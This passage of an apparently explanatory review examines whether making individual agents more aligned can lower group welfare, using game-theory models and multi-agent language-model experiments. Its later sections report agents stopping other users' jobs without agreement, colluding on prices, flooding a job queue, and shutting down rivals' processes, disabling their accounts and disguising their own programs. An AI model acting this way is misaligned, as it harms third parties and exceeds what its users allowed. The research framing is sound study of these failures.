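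Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that making either agent care more about the other enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which the pair learns to hunt. In their experiments with pairs, aligning one agent helped almost as much as aligning both. The benefit was less reliable in larger groups. Aligning one agent made a large difference in a group of five when that agent played against each of the others and they did not play among themselves. But when everyone played against everyone else, or when the lowest effort by any member determined the result for all, aligning even several agents sometimes made no difference.

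Alignment helps in the stag hunt because both agents prefer the same equilibrium. In the constructed game with x and y, by contrast, agent 2 gains from moves that hurt the group. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn against raising θ above 1, because in more complicated games an agent that values almost only its partner's reward may learn behaviour that is bad for itself and for the pair.

In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained teams that shared a reward and gave one member an additional goal, such as following a human convention in the cooperative card game Hanabi. This led the whole team to play by the convention, while teams without the extra goal seemed to get stuck in worse equilibria. Guiding one agent worked better than guiding all of them, perhaps because it is hard to learn non-conflicting extra goals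 for several agents. The researchers designed the added goal so that it never conflicted with the team's main task. A goal that did conflict might steer the team just as effectively towards a bad equilibrium, but they did not test that.

### Partners that anticipate learning

A learner can also account for how its partner learns. Malenfant and Richards trace this approach to 2017 work by Jakob Foerster and colleagues, in which each agent models how its own update will affect the other's. Using this knowledge to steer a partner is called opponent shaping. It can support cooperation, and a related correction made Malenfant and Richards' agents drop the key more reliably. But it can also let a selfish agent exploit a naive partner, one that treats everyone else as fixed.

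A constructed example uses the earlier three-country model of emission cuts, with the same benefits and costs but only two countries. Country 1 is a naive learner. Country 2 is selfish, and either learns naively too or works out in advance where country 1 will settle:

| Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 1 cuts | Country 2 cuts | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Naive | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.778 |
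| Aligned | Naive | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.781 |
| Selfish | Shapes country 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.740 |
| Aligned | Shapes country 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.725 |

Aligning country 1 raises welfare slightly if country 2 is naive, but lowers it by 2% if country 2 shapes country 1's behavior. In the second case, country 2 knows that country 1 will make up for part of any cut country 2 doesn't make, half if country 1 is selfish and two-thirds if it is aligned. So when country 1 is aligned, country 2 cuts only 0.1. Country 2's payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.45, while country 1's falls from 0.34 to 0.275.

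This reversal depends on which country anticipates the other. If the aligned country did the shaping, it would cut 0.43, its partner would cut 0.29, and welfare would be 0.786, the highest of all these cases. Opponent shaping gives a learner much the same power as commitment, so it helps the group when the aligned agent uses it but can hurt the group when a selfish agent does.

### Traffic that never settles

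Learning can also fail in a game with a single, ideal equilibrium and no conflict over where to go. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, study drivers who choose between two roads. The travel time on each road is proportional to its traffic. In equilibrium, both roads take equally long and total travel time is as low as possible. Each day, the drivers shift towards the road that was faster the day before. If a share x used the first road today, tomorrow's share is

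x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b))),

where b is the equilibrium share. The number a combines the amount of traffic, how quickly the roads slow down, and how strongly drivers react to a difference in travel times.

The drivers' choices settle down only if a is small enough. When the roads are identical, the limit is 8. Above it, too many drivers switch at once, the other road becomes crowded, and they all switch back the next day. As traffic grows, nearly everyone ends up on the same road each day, and total travel time approaches twice the minimum. When the roads differ, enough traffic makes the daily pattern chaotic. Enough traffic will push a over the limit no matter how weakly drivers react to yesterday's times.

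Chotibut and colleagues vary the amount of traffic, not what drivers want, so they don't report a reversal. A constructed extension of their model produces one when every driver becomes altruistic. On these roads, the delay a driver causes others equals the driver's own travel time, so an altruistic driver counts twice the travel time on either road. This leaves the equilibrium unchanged but doubles a. If a is 6 when everyone is selfish, the drivers settle at an even split. If everyone becomes altruistic, a rises to 12, the share on the first road alternates between about 7% and 93%, and total travel time is 74% above the minimum.

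With a = 6 and everyone close to undecided at the start, the swings begin once more than a third of the drivers are altruistic. Unlike in the game with x and y, slower learning eliminates the problem completely here, because altruists who react half as strongly to a given difference behave exactly like the selfish drivers they replaced. An engineer who changed an agent's objective without retuning its learning rate could easily miss this.

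The usual statistics could also hide the problem. Chotibut and colleagues prove that each road's average traffic over time converges to its equilibrium level even when the daily pattern is chaotic. A planner who looked only at monthly averages would see a perfect split between the roads, even though drivers sat in a jam every day.

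## When an agent serves its own principal more faithfully

The altruistic drivers and aligned learners discussed so far cared about the whole group. But developers usually build an AI agent to do what one user or company wants, and they call it better aligned when it does that more reliably. Korinek and Balwit call this direct alignment. They distinguish it from social alignment, which also counts the effects on everyone else.

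In their account, direct alignment can fail at three points. The principal may not know what it wants, it may not convey this correctly, or the agent may turn the right goal into the wrong actions. In one of their examples, Ted wants a résumé-screening system without racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data, but the system still learns the bias from names, addresses and schools. Correcting this would help both Ted and the applicants. But correcting an error in the recommendation system mentioned earlier, which keeps users engaged but polarises them, could make it do more harm.

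Suppose making an agent more faithful changes its principal's payoff by g and everyone else's total payoff by e, so that welfare changes by g + e. In Ted's case both are positive, while for the recommendation system g is positive and e is negative. Research on how companies pay their managers has found that g can also be negative, which means a principal can be worse off with an agent that shares its goal.

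### Managers who care about sales

The economist John Vickers showed in 1985 that a company's owner can earn more by hiring a manager who doesn't maximise profit. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) examined what happens when competing owners all write contracts that steer their managers away from maximising profit.

In a constructed version, two firms have no costs and sell at a price of 1 − Q, where Q is their total output. Each owner first announces a bonus b for every unit sold, and lowers the manager's basic salary so that the bonus costs nothing extra. The managers then choose their outputs at the same time. Manager i maximises profit plus bonus, qᵢ(1 − Q) + bᵢqᵢ, which leads to

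qᵢ = (1 + 2bᵢ − bⱼ)/3.

Owner i's profit is therefore (1 − bᵢ − bⱼ)(1 + 2bᵢ − bⱼ)/9, and the bonus that maximises it is (1 − bⱼ)/4. If both owners choose their best bonus, each pays 0.2 per unit. The first row below shows the result, and the other two show what happens when managers become pure profit-maximisers:

| | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Owner 1's profit | Owner 2's profit | Buyers' gain | Welfare |
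|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both managers get the bonus | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.320 | 0.480 |
| Manager 1 maximises profit | 0.267 | 0.467 | 0.071 | 0.124 | 0.269 | 0.464 |
| Both maximise profit | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.444 |

When manager 1 starts to share its owner's goal, the owner's profit falls by 11% and welfare falls by 3%. The owner's loss, unlike the welfare loss, is due entirely to manager 2's response. If manager 2 kept producing 0.4, manager 1 would cut its output to 0.3, the price would rise, and owner 1 would earn 0.090, more than before. Instead, manager 2 responds to the higher price by producing more, and manager 1 then cuts its output again.

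The bonus had prevented it by committing manager 1 to a high output. Manager 2 knew this and held back. The owner couldn't have achieved the same by running the firm personally and promising a high output, because a profit-maximiser whose rival produces 0.4 would rather produce 0.3.

Welfare falls because buyers gain from output that owners would rather restrict. If manager 2 hadn't responded, welfare would have dropped further, to 0.455. Each bonus happened to make a manager produce as much as an agent with an alignment weight of θ = 0.5 would. The owners didn't intend to help buyers, but the bonuses offset part of the harm from having only two sellers, much as monopoly offset pollution in the earlier example.

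An owner gains most from a bonus when the other owner doesn't offer one. The best bonus in that case is 0.25, which raises profit from 0.111 to 0.125, the same as the firm would earn if it could choose its output first. Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo (2021), in *Our product is unique*, note that this advantage disappears when competitors do the same. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma because each wants to offer a bonus whatever the other does, but each earns only 0.080 when both offer one, compared with 0.111 when neither does.

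The rival also has to know about the contract. If owner 1 could secretly drop the bonus while manager 2 still expected an output of 0.4, owner 1 would earn 0.090 instead of 0.080. The owner therefore has a reason to withdraw a secret bonus, so it doesn't work as a commitment.

One owner can still gain when both use this strategy. In Buchen and colleagues' model, each owner hires a manager who overestimates how different the firm's product is from its competitor's and therefore produces more. Suppose buyers value one product 10% more and the two products are close substitutes (0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical). According to the model's formulas, the firm with the more valued product then earns about 5% more profit than it would with unbiased managers, while the other firm earns about a third less.

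### The opposite result with prices

When firms compete on price, owners prefer managers who sell less than a profit-maximiser would. Fershtman and Judd find that such managers receive less than the marginal profit on what they sell. Sklivas (1987) finds that delegation moves quantity competition towards perfect competition and price competition towards collusion.

An extension of the price-setting market from the section on strategic substitutes and complements shows this. If each owner chooses its best contract, both charge their managers a penalty of about 0.045 per unit sold. Prices settle at 0.364 and welfare is 0.579. If manager 1 then maximises only profit, it lowers its price, manager 2 lowers its own a little, and welfare rises to 0.586. Owner 1's profit still falls, but only from 0.1543 to 0.1536. If manager 2 also switches to maximising only profit, welfare rises further, to 0.593.

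So in both markets an owner loses by making its manager more faithful, while the public loses in one and gains in the other. Even an owner that wants to maximise welfare may prefer a manager with a different goal. *Incentive schemes as strategic variables* (1995) finds that a government can raise welfare by basing the pay of a public firm's manager on a mixture of profit and sales.

### Delegation games

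Whether the first step in the quantity market does harm depends on whether the buyers are counted. When manager 1 becomes faithful, the owners' combined profit rises from 0.160 to 0.196, so the change looks like a success if only the owners count. In the delegation games of Sourbut and colleagues, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Welfare is the principals' average payoff, so only principals count.

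The framework separates four things that can go wrong:

- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite. The measure first puts both sets of payoffs on a common scale, since multiplying all of someone's payoffs by ten doesn't change what they prefer.
- Individual capability is how much of the payoff within its reach an agent obtains, given what the others do. An agent that always plays a best response scores 1.
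- Collective alignment measures how close each agent's preferences are to the welfare of all the agents together. It is 1 only if they all want the same thing.
- Collective capability measures how well the agents overcome their conflicts, whether through promises, messages or norms. For agents that make no mistakes, 0 guarantees only the worst equilibrium and 1 guarantees the highest total available to them.

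In the main example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to each car, and a seafront road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers the value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the seafront. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they split up, they average 4. Cars with no collective capability may therefore get only 3 each, even if each serves its passenger perfectly, while cars with full collective capability average 4.

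Sourbut and colleagues prove that the principals' average loss, compared with the best outcome available to them, is at most

(4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

The first term covers individual misalignment. IAᵢ is agent i's individual alignment, m̂ᵢ is the strength of its principal's preferences, n is the number of principals, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance between preferences. The second term covers the agents' mistakes and their failure to cooperate. CC is collective capability, w* is the agents' highest possible average payoff, w₀ is their average in the worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the worst they can do if they make mistakes. The factor r converts agents' payoffs into principals' payoffs.

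R is zero if all the agents have the same conversion rate or the same preferences. Otherwise, even faithful, capable agents can choose badly. Suppose two agents must jointly choose between a plan worth 2 to the first principal and one worth 3 to the second. If the first agent counts each unit of its principal's payoff twice, the agents compare 4 with 3 and pick the first plan. Each agent ranks the plans as its principal does, but the principals together get 2 instead of 3.

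### Raising one measure alone

The upper bound on the loss falls as individual alignment rises, but the actual loss can still grow. A constructed prisoner's dilemma gives an extreme case. Two principals get 100 each if their agents cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one agent defects, its principal gets 101 and the other gets 0. Two agents that always cooperate produce a total of 200. If one becomes perfectly faithful to its principal, it defects and the total falls to 101. If both become perfectly faithful, the total falls to 2.

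This isn't a clean test of individual alignment, because making an agent faithful may also bring it into greater conflict with the other agent. In another constructed game, only one measure changes. Agent 1 decides whether to help, which costs principal 1 a unit and gives principal 2 two units. Agent 2 decides whether to work, which gives principal 1 one unit and principal 2 two. Principal 1 also starts with one unit:

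| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Principal 1 gets | Principal 2 gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Works | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Doesn't help | Works | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Helps | Doesn't work | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Doesn't help | Doesn't work | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Agent 2 is faithful and always works. Agent 1 at first wants the exact opposite of what its principal wants, so it helps, and the total is 5. When agent 1 becomes perfectly faithful, its individual alignment rises from 0 to 1, but it stops helping and the total drops to 4. Both agents always play best responses, and they have no way to improve on the equilibrium before or after the change. Sourbut and colleagues' formula gives a collective alignment of 0.37 in both cases, because agent 1's preferences are never correlated with agent 2's.

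The bound on the average loss falls from 2.83 to 0.5, while the actual average loss rises from 0 to 0.5. So raising individual alignment alone can lower welfare in this framework, even when no other agent responds. The harm wouldn't occur if the agents had enough collective capability. With a collective capability of 0.9, two faithful agents would need to reach a total of at least 4.9, so agent 1 would keep helping, perhaps in return for a payment.

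Making an individual agent more capable can also do harm. A faithful but clumsy agent 1 might help by accident where a more competent one wouldn't. Better cooperation among agents can hurt their principals too, if the agents pursue something the principals don't want.

Sourbut and colleagues varied one of the four measures at a time, usually fixing the others at 0.9. At each step, they generated 25 random games, most with about ten outcomes, and calculated the principals' average welfare, which rose with all four measures. They judge that alignment mattered more than capability in these games because agents can coordinate fairly easily when a game is small. The overall pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes and when they fixed the other measures at different values.

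These results are good evidence that faithful agents help in a typical random game. But each step uses new games, so the averages could hide many games in which a more faithful agent lowers welfare. Markets and shared budgets also differ from random games because they often give every principal a reason to want more than its share.

The researchers also tried to estimate the four measures from limited observations. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability because it requires only a sample of outcomes and payoffs. To estimate capability, an observer has to know what the agents could have achieved, so they need to see the agents act both alone and together.

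### One agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested language models in a setting much like a delegation game. Their study, part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, compares a team in which each user has a separate agent with a single coordinator that serves all the users. It covers 77 scenarios in four environments:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.
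- Four programmers want their changes to a shared codebase tested and merged before a release deadline, but there isn't time for all of them.
- Urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic, so booking one means moving a routine patient to another time.
- Groups of 4 to 16 people order food or book a trip together, and one of them makes a specific request.

The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 called sol and terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max, though not every model took part in every environment. For the two Claude models, teams whose agents could exchange messages compared with the coordinator as follows:

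| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patient booked in time and routine patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders, the coordinator fulfilled the specific request about twice as often as the team. The gap also depended on the model and on who held which information. When facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls, the clinic team trailed the coordinator by 8 percentage points with Qwen3.8-max and by 36 with GPT-5.6-sol. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the gap ranged from 0.3 points with GPT-5.6-terra to 12 with Opus 5.

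Communication was essential in some environments but not in others. Without it, teams sharing a token budget achieved only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%).

The transcripts suggest several causes. As teams sharing a token budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, another agent nearly always sent the specific request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived in time in only 47–67% of cases. When it didn't, the final order honoured the request much less often.

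Different problems needed different fixes:

- Adding a lead agent improved Claude teams sharing a token budget at every team size. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, the lead brought teams of 4 and 8 above the coordinator.
- In the code environment, teams reached 97% when every agent knew the release manager's priorities and a lead dropped the least important change at the start.
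- Clinic teams rose to 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5 when the agents had instructions to insist on a same-day booking, act on information from other callers, and finish booking before ending a call.
- For group orders, the researchers reran cases that had failed. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of them with Opus 5 and 62% with Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% for a plain rerun. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference.

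Some of these teams beat the coordinator partly because they had better instructions. The lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good per token, while the coordinator was told only "Do your best for everyone."

### What the comparison says about faithfulness

The coordinator differs from a team agent in whom it serves, but it also sees every user's request from the start and can act without waiting for anyone's reply. The gap could therefore come from missing information, slow communication or agents serving different users, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Paliskara and colleagues never vary how faithfully an agent serves its user, so the study can't show that more faithful agents make a group worse off.

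Several of the failures look like cases where an agent wasn't faithful enough to its principal. In one token-budget scenario, four researchers have jobs that together need 288 million tokens, and the budget is 100 million. Nadia needs her results for a decision on Monday. Rosa's job would use 90 million tokens, but she tells her agent that Friday is fine and that it should let other jobs go first if tokens are short that night. All the jobs start automatically, so if Rosa's agent does nothing, her job competes with Nadia's. An agent that did what Rosa asked would withdraw her job, which would also help Nadia.

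The clinic results suggest the same thing. When Sonnet 5's agents failed to get an urgent patient seen in time, they had often offered a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department instead. The instructions that worked made agents push harder for their own patients, and they raised the success rate even though success also required rebooking the patients who were displaced. But every agent received the instructions, which also included advice on using information, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of making one agent more faithful.

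In the token-budget environment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement about 4 to 7 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. This behaviour is harder to interpret because the agents may have been favouring their own users, or stopping work that mattered less.

A direct test would keep the team, the requests and the messages the same, and change only how much weight one agent gives to its own user. It would measure the results separately for that user and for the whole group, because both can fall, as in the managers' example.

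## What experiments with language-model agents show

A direct test for reversals would vary how aligned some agents are, keep the rest of the group the same, and measure how well the whole group does. Few studies of language-model agents do all three. Many that seem to show reversals vary something else, such as the agents' capabilities or whether they work alone or in a team.

### Mixing cooperative and selfish strategies

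Willis and colleagues came close to such a test by asking three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for three games of 20 rounds each. The games were the Collective Risk Dilemma, the public goods game, and one in which players harvest a resource that regrows unless they take too much. Some requests asked for a Collective strategy, using the word "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial", and others asked for a Selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". The model described its strategy in plain language and then turned it into a program. The researchers collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game.

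They then formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 strategies from the same model and ran every possible mix of Collective and Selfish members 200 times. They measured welfare on a scale from 0%, the lowest total the game allows, to 100%, the highest.

In the Collective Risk Dilemma, a group succeeds in a round if at least half its members contribute. With four players, the payoffs are the same as in the threshold game introduced earlier. Welfare was highest when about half the members were Collective. Claude groups did well once the Collective share reached about 40%, GPT groups at 45% and Gemini groups at 50%. As the share rose further, welfare fell because more members contributed than the group needed. This loss is limited, since welfare would still reach 75% in a large group where everyone always contributed.

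In the other two games, additional Collective members mostly helped. In the public goods game, welfare in Claude and GPT groups collapsed once the Collective share dropped to around 40%. Gemini groups did well even when every member was Selfish, because Gemini's Selfish strategies are more likely to start by contributing. But Gemini groups did poorly in the shared resource game, where even an all-Collective group of 64 reached only 50%.

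The researchers drew new strategies for every run, so they never replaced one member of a particular group. But on average, going from 32 to 33 Collective members in a group of 64 has the same effect as replacing one randomly chosen Selfish member with a Collective one and keeping the other 63 the same. The decline beyond the peak is therefore evidence that making one more agent cooperative can lower welfare.

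Whether this result counts as a reversal depends on what "better aligned" means. The prompts changed the agents' disposition, and words like "altruistic" mostly led the models to contribute. Willis and colleagues profiled each strategy by running it against every possible sequence of contributions by three opponents over seven rounds. In the Collective Risk Dilemma, Collective strategies contributed 70% to 91% of the time and Selfish ones 19% to 24%.

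A welfare-maximising agent that expects the others to repeat their last move would contribute only after seeing exactly one other contributor, which happens in a quarter of these cases. The Selfish strategies were therefore closer to this agent in how often they contributed than the Collective strategies were. The Collective strategies came closer to the ideal-world rule "always contribute", so the result supports the claim only in that sense. The result also doesn't depend on other agents responding harmfully, because the extra contributions are wasted even if nobody reacts to them.

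### When users copy whatever pays

Willis and colleagues also let the mix change over time. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant, who tended to copy the model and attitude of peers with higher payoffs. The table shows the state of the population after 2,000 rounds of copying. The last column is a calculation from the games' rules, for comparison:

| Game | Group size | Users with a Collective assistant | Welfare | Welfare if nobody ever cooperates |
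|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | 0% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | 0% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | 14% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | 24% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% | 0% |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15% | 0% |

In groups of 64, selfishness took over in all three games. The 23% score in the Collective Risk Dilemma is no better than the 4% in the public goods game. In the Collective Risk Dilemma, a group that falls just one contributor short scores zero, so a group with no contributors scores 24%. The simulated population scored slightly lower because about two of the 64 players still contributed in vain.

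The population changed by copying high earners, and nobody made an agent better aligned, so this isn't a reversal. But the researchers suggest how Collective strategies could help selfishness spread. If more members contribute than the group needs, a Selfish member can keep its unit and the group will still reach the threshold. Selfish strategies then earn more, so more users copy them. One could test this by adding a few unconditional contributors to the starting population and seeing whether it ends up more selfish.

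The main findings hardly changed when users played 16 games between revisions instead of 4. When users reacted more strongly to differences in payoffs, generally fewer of them stayed Collective. Players in these games have only two options, can't communicate, and see how many others cooperated but not who. Real assistants would usually have more ways to respond to a cooperative partner.

### Making the whole group more altruistic

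Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, put a number on alignment, much as θ does. Each of their agents maximises

(1 − λ) × its own payoff + λ × the group's average payoff.

The n agents share a resource with a fixed capacity, such as a limit on requests to an online service. An agent gains 1 from each unit it uses. Each unit of total use above capacity costs the group β, which the agents share equally. Once the resource is overloaded, using another unit changes the agent's own payoff by 1 − β/n and the group's total by 1 − β. The agent stops wanting more when

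(1 − λ)(1 − β/n) + λ(1 − β)/n ≤ 0,

which means that λ is at least (n − β)/(n − 1). With five agents, the threshold is 0.85 if β is 1.6 and 0.5 if β is 3. Since θ applies to the total payoff and λ to the average, these correspond to θ = 0.53 and θ = 0.17.

In experiments with five small language models, overload was common at low weights and fell sharply as λ approached 0.85, while welfare rose over the same range. With β = 3, which the researchers tried on one model, the change came at about 0.5, as predicted. However, the models only proposed levels of use, and a formula chose among them, so the results reflect the formula more than the models' own judgement. Unlike the theory, the formula also scores an agent's use as a share of the most it may use, so the close match with the predictions depends partly on where that limit is set.

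Mumcu and Yilmaz always gave all five agents the same weight and leave mixed groups to future work. A constructed calculation suggests that a mixed group would not show a reversal in this game. Suppose the capacity is 20, β is 1.6, and each agent may use up to 10 units. Selfish agents use 10 whatever the others do. Fully aligned agents use only what fits within the capacity:

| Aligned agents out of five | Total use | Welfare |
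|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2 |
| 1 | 40 | 8 |
| 2 | 30 | 14 |
| 3 or more | 20 | 20 |

Since selfish agents don't react to anyone's restraint, aligning one more agent can't make the outcome worse.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared groups in which none, half or all of the agents were altruists. The agents fish from a shared stock, may punish one another, and set limits for the group. They must work out from experience how their actions affect their payoffs.

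The first experiments used simple rule-based agents. All-altruist groups survived longest when fish regrew slowly, but half-altruist groups did best when fish regrew quickly. The researchers attribute the mixed groups' advantage to their more varied starting strategies, which let them find good strategies sooner by copying successful members. If so, making the rest of a mixed group altruistic does harm by reducing variety, a different mechanism from those in the economic models.

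Language-model agents did not reproduce this result consistently. When fish regrew quickly, groups of smaller models often survived longer if they started selfish, and altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved. Groups of Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o lasted about 30 rounds whatever their starting attitude. The share of altruists explained about 2% of the variation in survival time, while the choice of model explained 28%.

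These results come from ten runs per condition, and "altruistic" meant only that an agent started with a sentence such as "Preserve the lake for future generations". The researchers measured survival, not total payoff. A run ended as soon as one agent starved, so a group could fail because one member was too restrained, even if the others had plenty.

### Teams, and the effect of one responsible member

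Teams and single agents scored very differently on some of the tasks that Shen and colleagues gave to both. When a bank asked how to earn more from consumer loans, a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent declined to target the most profitable customers, whom it saw as victims of predatory lending. A team of agents running the same model proposed to find customers in low-income areas and refinance their loans automatically. The single agent scored 0.1 on business goals and 1.0 on ethics, out of a maximum of 1, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. With the later Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics was much smaller across the consultancy tasks.

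In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such gaps. In one task, either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight coders writes a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program must catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient, which is impossible with the test data.

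With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs, missing about 17 more of the 28 cases in the test set. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A model's gap on this task poorly predicted its gap on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

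The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders in a team tended to stick to their own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours removed 84% of the average gap. The evidence is weaker for the news task, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The evidence is also correlational, and the language model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome.

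They tried several changes to the team. This table shows how many more sepsis cases the programs caught than those of an unchanged team, averaged across models:

| Change | Gain (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 | 74% |
| One coder leads on safety | 26 | 76% |
| Manager writes a safety document | 15 | 6% |
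| Safety lead and document | 32 | 62% |

In this study's closest test of improving one member of a fixed team, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. This helped on average, but less reliably with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1 than with the other models. The role also gave the coder more authority, so the new goal alone may not explain the benefit. When the researchers instead told every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole program, the gap did not close.

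An aligned agent's influence on its team may depend more on its authority than on its good intentions. In the consultancy teams that Shen and colleagues studied, agents ignored teammates that raised ethical concerns. When Srinivasan and colleagues gave one agent in such a team explicit authority over ethics, the team's proposals scored higher than a single agent's, at least with Opus 4.1.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that can isolate the effect of one agent's disposition. Agents harvest a shared resource, and a leader proposes a policy and sees how much everyone actually took. In some groups, the researchers gave a single permanent leader a disposition between altruistic and competitive and kept the other agents neutral. Their main result, however, is that elected leadership raised welfare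 by 55% and survival time by 129%.

They also describe an earlier result that looks more like a reversal. Slumbers and colleagues (2025) found that less altruistic leaders were generally better at keeping a simulated Mars colony alive, and suspect that selfish leaders were better at pressing others to contribute to its upkeep. If so, the altruistic leaders would resemble the benevolent agents in repeated games who can no longer deter cheating. But the result concerns survival, not total payoff, and a leader's disposition may matter more than an ordinary member's.

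### More capable agents

Johnson's experiment varied the agents' ability, not their alignment, and its results depend heavily on his baseline. When the shared resource had room for only one of the seven agents, the most sophisticated population overloaded it 91.5% of the time. The simplest population, which flipped coins weighted to match the capacity, would overload it only 26% of the time, but with fair coins that figure would be 94%. At this capacity, then, the simple agents did better because of the information built into them rather than their simplicity.

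Johnson's models are tiny by current standards, with between 124 million and 410 million parameters. He cites an experiment by Mori and colleagues in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same game and the more capable models did worse.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, found a similar pattern in tasks where agents lose nothing by helping others. Given identical instructions to maximise the group's revenue, OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the smaller o3-mini achieved 50%. This is also a reason for caution about experiments that vary alignment through prompts, because agents given the same goal can behave very differently.

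### Collusion, flooded queues and turf wars

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, and each had to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a private channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

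These sellers served their principals well at the buyers' expense, so the experiment shows that faithful agents can harm people they don't represent. Testing whether greater faithfulness makes the harm worse would require replacing a seller with a less faithful one, such as an agent that sometimes undercuts the others for no gain, and comparing the results.

In another experiment, agents competed to run jobs on a system with limited capacity. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the agents adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time. Anthropic's explanation for such failures is that copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. Aligning one copy would probably also make it different from the rest, so an experiment would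 need to separate the effect of alignment from the effect of that difference.

The agents behaved worst when their instructions conflicted. The researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not mention the other copies. The agents shut down each other's processes, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking out the others or never ended.

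An agent that stands down in this situation follows its own user's instruction less closely but leaves the three users better off together. This fits the idea that faithfulness to one principal can hurt the group. However, the model used for all three agents varied between runs, and newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides faithfulness. Anthropic concludes that aligning individual agents doesn't naturally produce coordination. The experiments support that conclusion, but they don't show that better individual alignment makes coordination worse.

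Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, catalogue 15 kinds of collective failure, including collusion, deference to authority and conformity. To isolate causes, they changed how the agents communicated, who had authority and what the incentives were, while keeping the agents' objectives the same. A test for reversals would change the objectives and keep the rest the same. They also found that warnings against collusion or instructions to be fair often failed when agents still gained from exploitation. If an experiment uses such instructions to vary alignment and finds no effect, the instructions may not have worked.

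### Whether the agents respond to one another

Making one agent put more weight on welfare can lower welfare only if other agents respond, so it matters whether language-model agents react to each other or mostly follow fixed habits.

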